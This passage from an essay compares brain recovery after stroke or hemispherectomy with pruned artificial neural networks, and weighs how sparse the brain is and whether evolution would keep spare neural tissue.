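A person who has had a stroke has to live with the damaged brain while it relearns. The injury also changes the experience the brain learns from. Someone who can't move a hand gets little practice with it, and someone with aphasia may have fewer conversations.

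Recovery is slow. Hawks quotes a 1999 study by Boatman and colleagues of six children aged 7 to 14 who had the cortex of the left hemisphere surgically removed after at least five years of normal language. Within 16 days they could tell speech sounds apart better than just before the operation. Other language abilities remained severely impaired for at least six months. After a year, they understood language at least as well as before surgery, but most of what they said was single words. Apparently the right hemisphere could already recognise speech sounds but had to learn to produce sentences.

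One advantage people have over pruned networks is that their brains keep learning, whereas a pruned network's weights stay fixed unless someone retrains it. Hawks argues that teaching and therapy are a large part of why some patients do well, but that many fall behind even with this help.

In Varier and colleagues' model, earlier lesions did more harm, which points to another difference between pruning and brain loss. A pruned network is retrained on a task it was already trained on, whereas an infant who loses a hemisphere has little to relearn and must learn for the first time with half the neurons. The infant's situation is closer to that of a small network trained from scratch, which often performs worse than a large network pruned to the same size. But the remaining hemisphere has grown according to genetic instructions, unlike a small network with random initial weights, and nobody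 has worked out how much that makes up for its size.

### A brain that is already sparse

Pruned networks start dense, but the brain does not. A typical neuron has several thousand synapses. Taking 5,000 as a round figure, and counting each synapse as a link to a different neuron, the share of possible connections that exist is

5,000 / 86,000,000,000 = 0.00000006

or about one in 17 million. If a young child has twice as many synapses, the figure is one in 8.6 million. Childhood pruning therefore takes the brain from extremely sparse to slightly sparser, and nothing like the dense starting point of an artificial network ever exists.

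The tiny, sparsely connected cells of the cerebellum dominate this average. For the cortex alone, the adult density reported in *Synaptic density in human frontal cortex* and a volume of 523.5 millilitres would give about 580 trillion synapses, or 36,000 for each of 16 billion neurons. The lower density from the cortical model cited earlier, 660 million per cubic millimetre, would give about 22,000 per neuron. At either density, fewer than one in 400,000 of the possible connections within the cortex exists. The estimate is rough because the 1979 counts come from a single layer of one area.

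These ratios make the brain look more heavily pruned than any artificial network, but they count pairs of neurons that could never meet because they sit centimetres apart. Connections between regions are denser. Kaiser's map of the cat brain has 1,139 of the 4,160 possible one-way links between 65 regions, or 27%. A brain is sparse mainly because fibres take up space and energy, so a low share of possible connections doesn't show how many of the existing ones a person could lose.

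The 90% figure may not apply to the adult brain, because it describes how much engineers can remove from a network that began with every possible connection, most of which it may never have needed. Networks that learned while sparse, like those of Gao and colleagues, are a better comparison, and they may have few weights to spare. The adult brain has also already been pruned, and pruning made Lusch and colleagues' digit-recognition network more vulnerable to random damage. Nobody has measured whether the adult brain is fragile in the same way.

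### Would evolution keep tissue that does nothing?

Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection should have removed any that did nothing. Gwern adds that the same pressure acts on other animals. If large amounts of neural tissue did nothing, we should find pairs of closely related species that behave the same even though one has 20 times as many neurons as the other.

This is a strong argument against tissue that is always useless, but a weaker one against tissue that is useful only some of the time. Pruning suggests that the extra tissue could be useful for learning. Large networks learn things that small ones can't, even when a small network could store the result. Engineers can train a large network once, shrink it, and copy the small version, but nobody can copy an adult's trained brain into a baby. As Gwern points out, every brain has to learn almost from scratch, so each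 person needs the full-sized version, and natural selection can't replace it with the compact one.

If the extra capacity were useful only for learning, the brain ought to discard it once learning slows down. The brain does discard synapses, up to two-thirds of them in some areas by age 30, but it keeps nearly all its neurons. This suggests that adults still need those neurons or that removing them would save too little. Adults keep learning, and a skill they use once in ten years can still save their lives.

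Protection against injury is a less convincing explanation for spare brain tissue. Spare tissue could help people cope with small, common losses, such as those from minor blows to the head and ageing. But people are unlikely to have evolved a reserve for losing half the cortex, because few of our ancestors would have survived such an injury and had children afterwards. The capacity that lets a child recover from hemispherectomy probably evolved for something else, most likely learning.

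Hawks raises another problem with drawing conclusions about evolution from these patients. Natural selection could certainly halve the size of the human brain, since that would only reverse what happened over the past two million years or so, but it is unclear whether humans would keep their abilities. Patients can't show this, because people with full-sized brains teach and look after them, and because weaknesses in movement and sensation that a modern patient can manage would have been far more dangerous to a hunter.

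Natural selection can also remove useful tissue if it uses too much energy for the benefit it provides. In Chechik and colleagues' network, every synapse helps a little, and the weakest are removed because energy is scarce. By the same logic, a brain that has already shed its least valuable connections should have few left that it can lose without harm. A person who loses a large amount of healthy tissue should then be worse off in some way, even if the effect isn't noticeable in everyday life.
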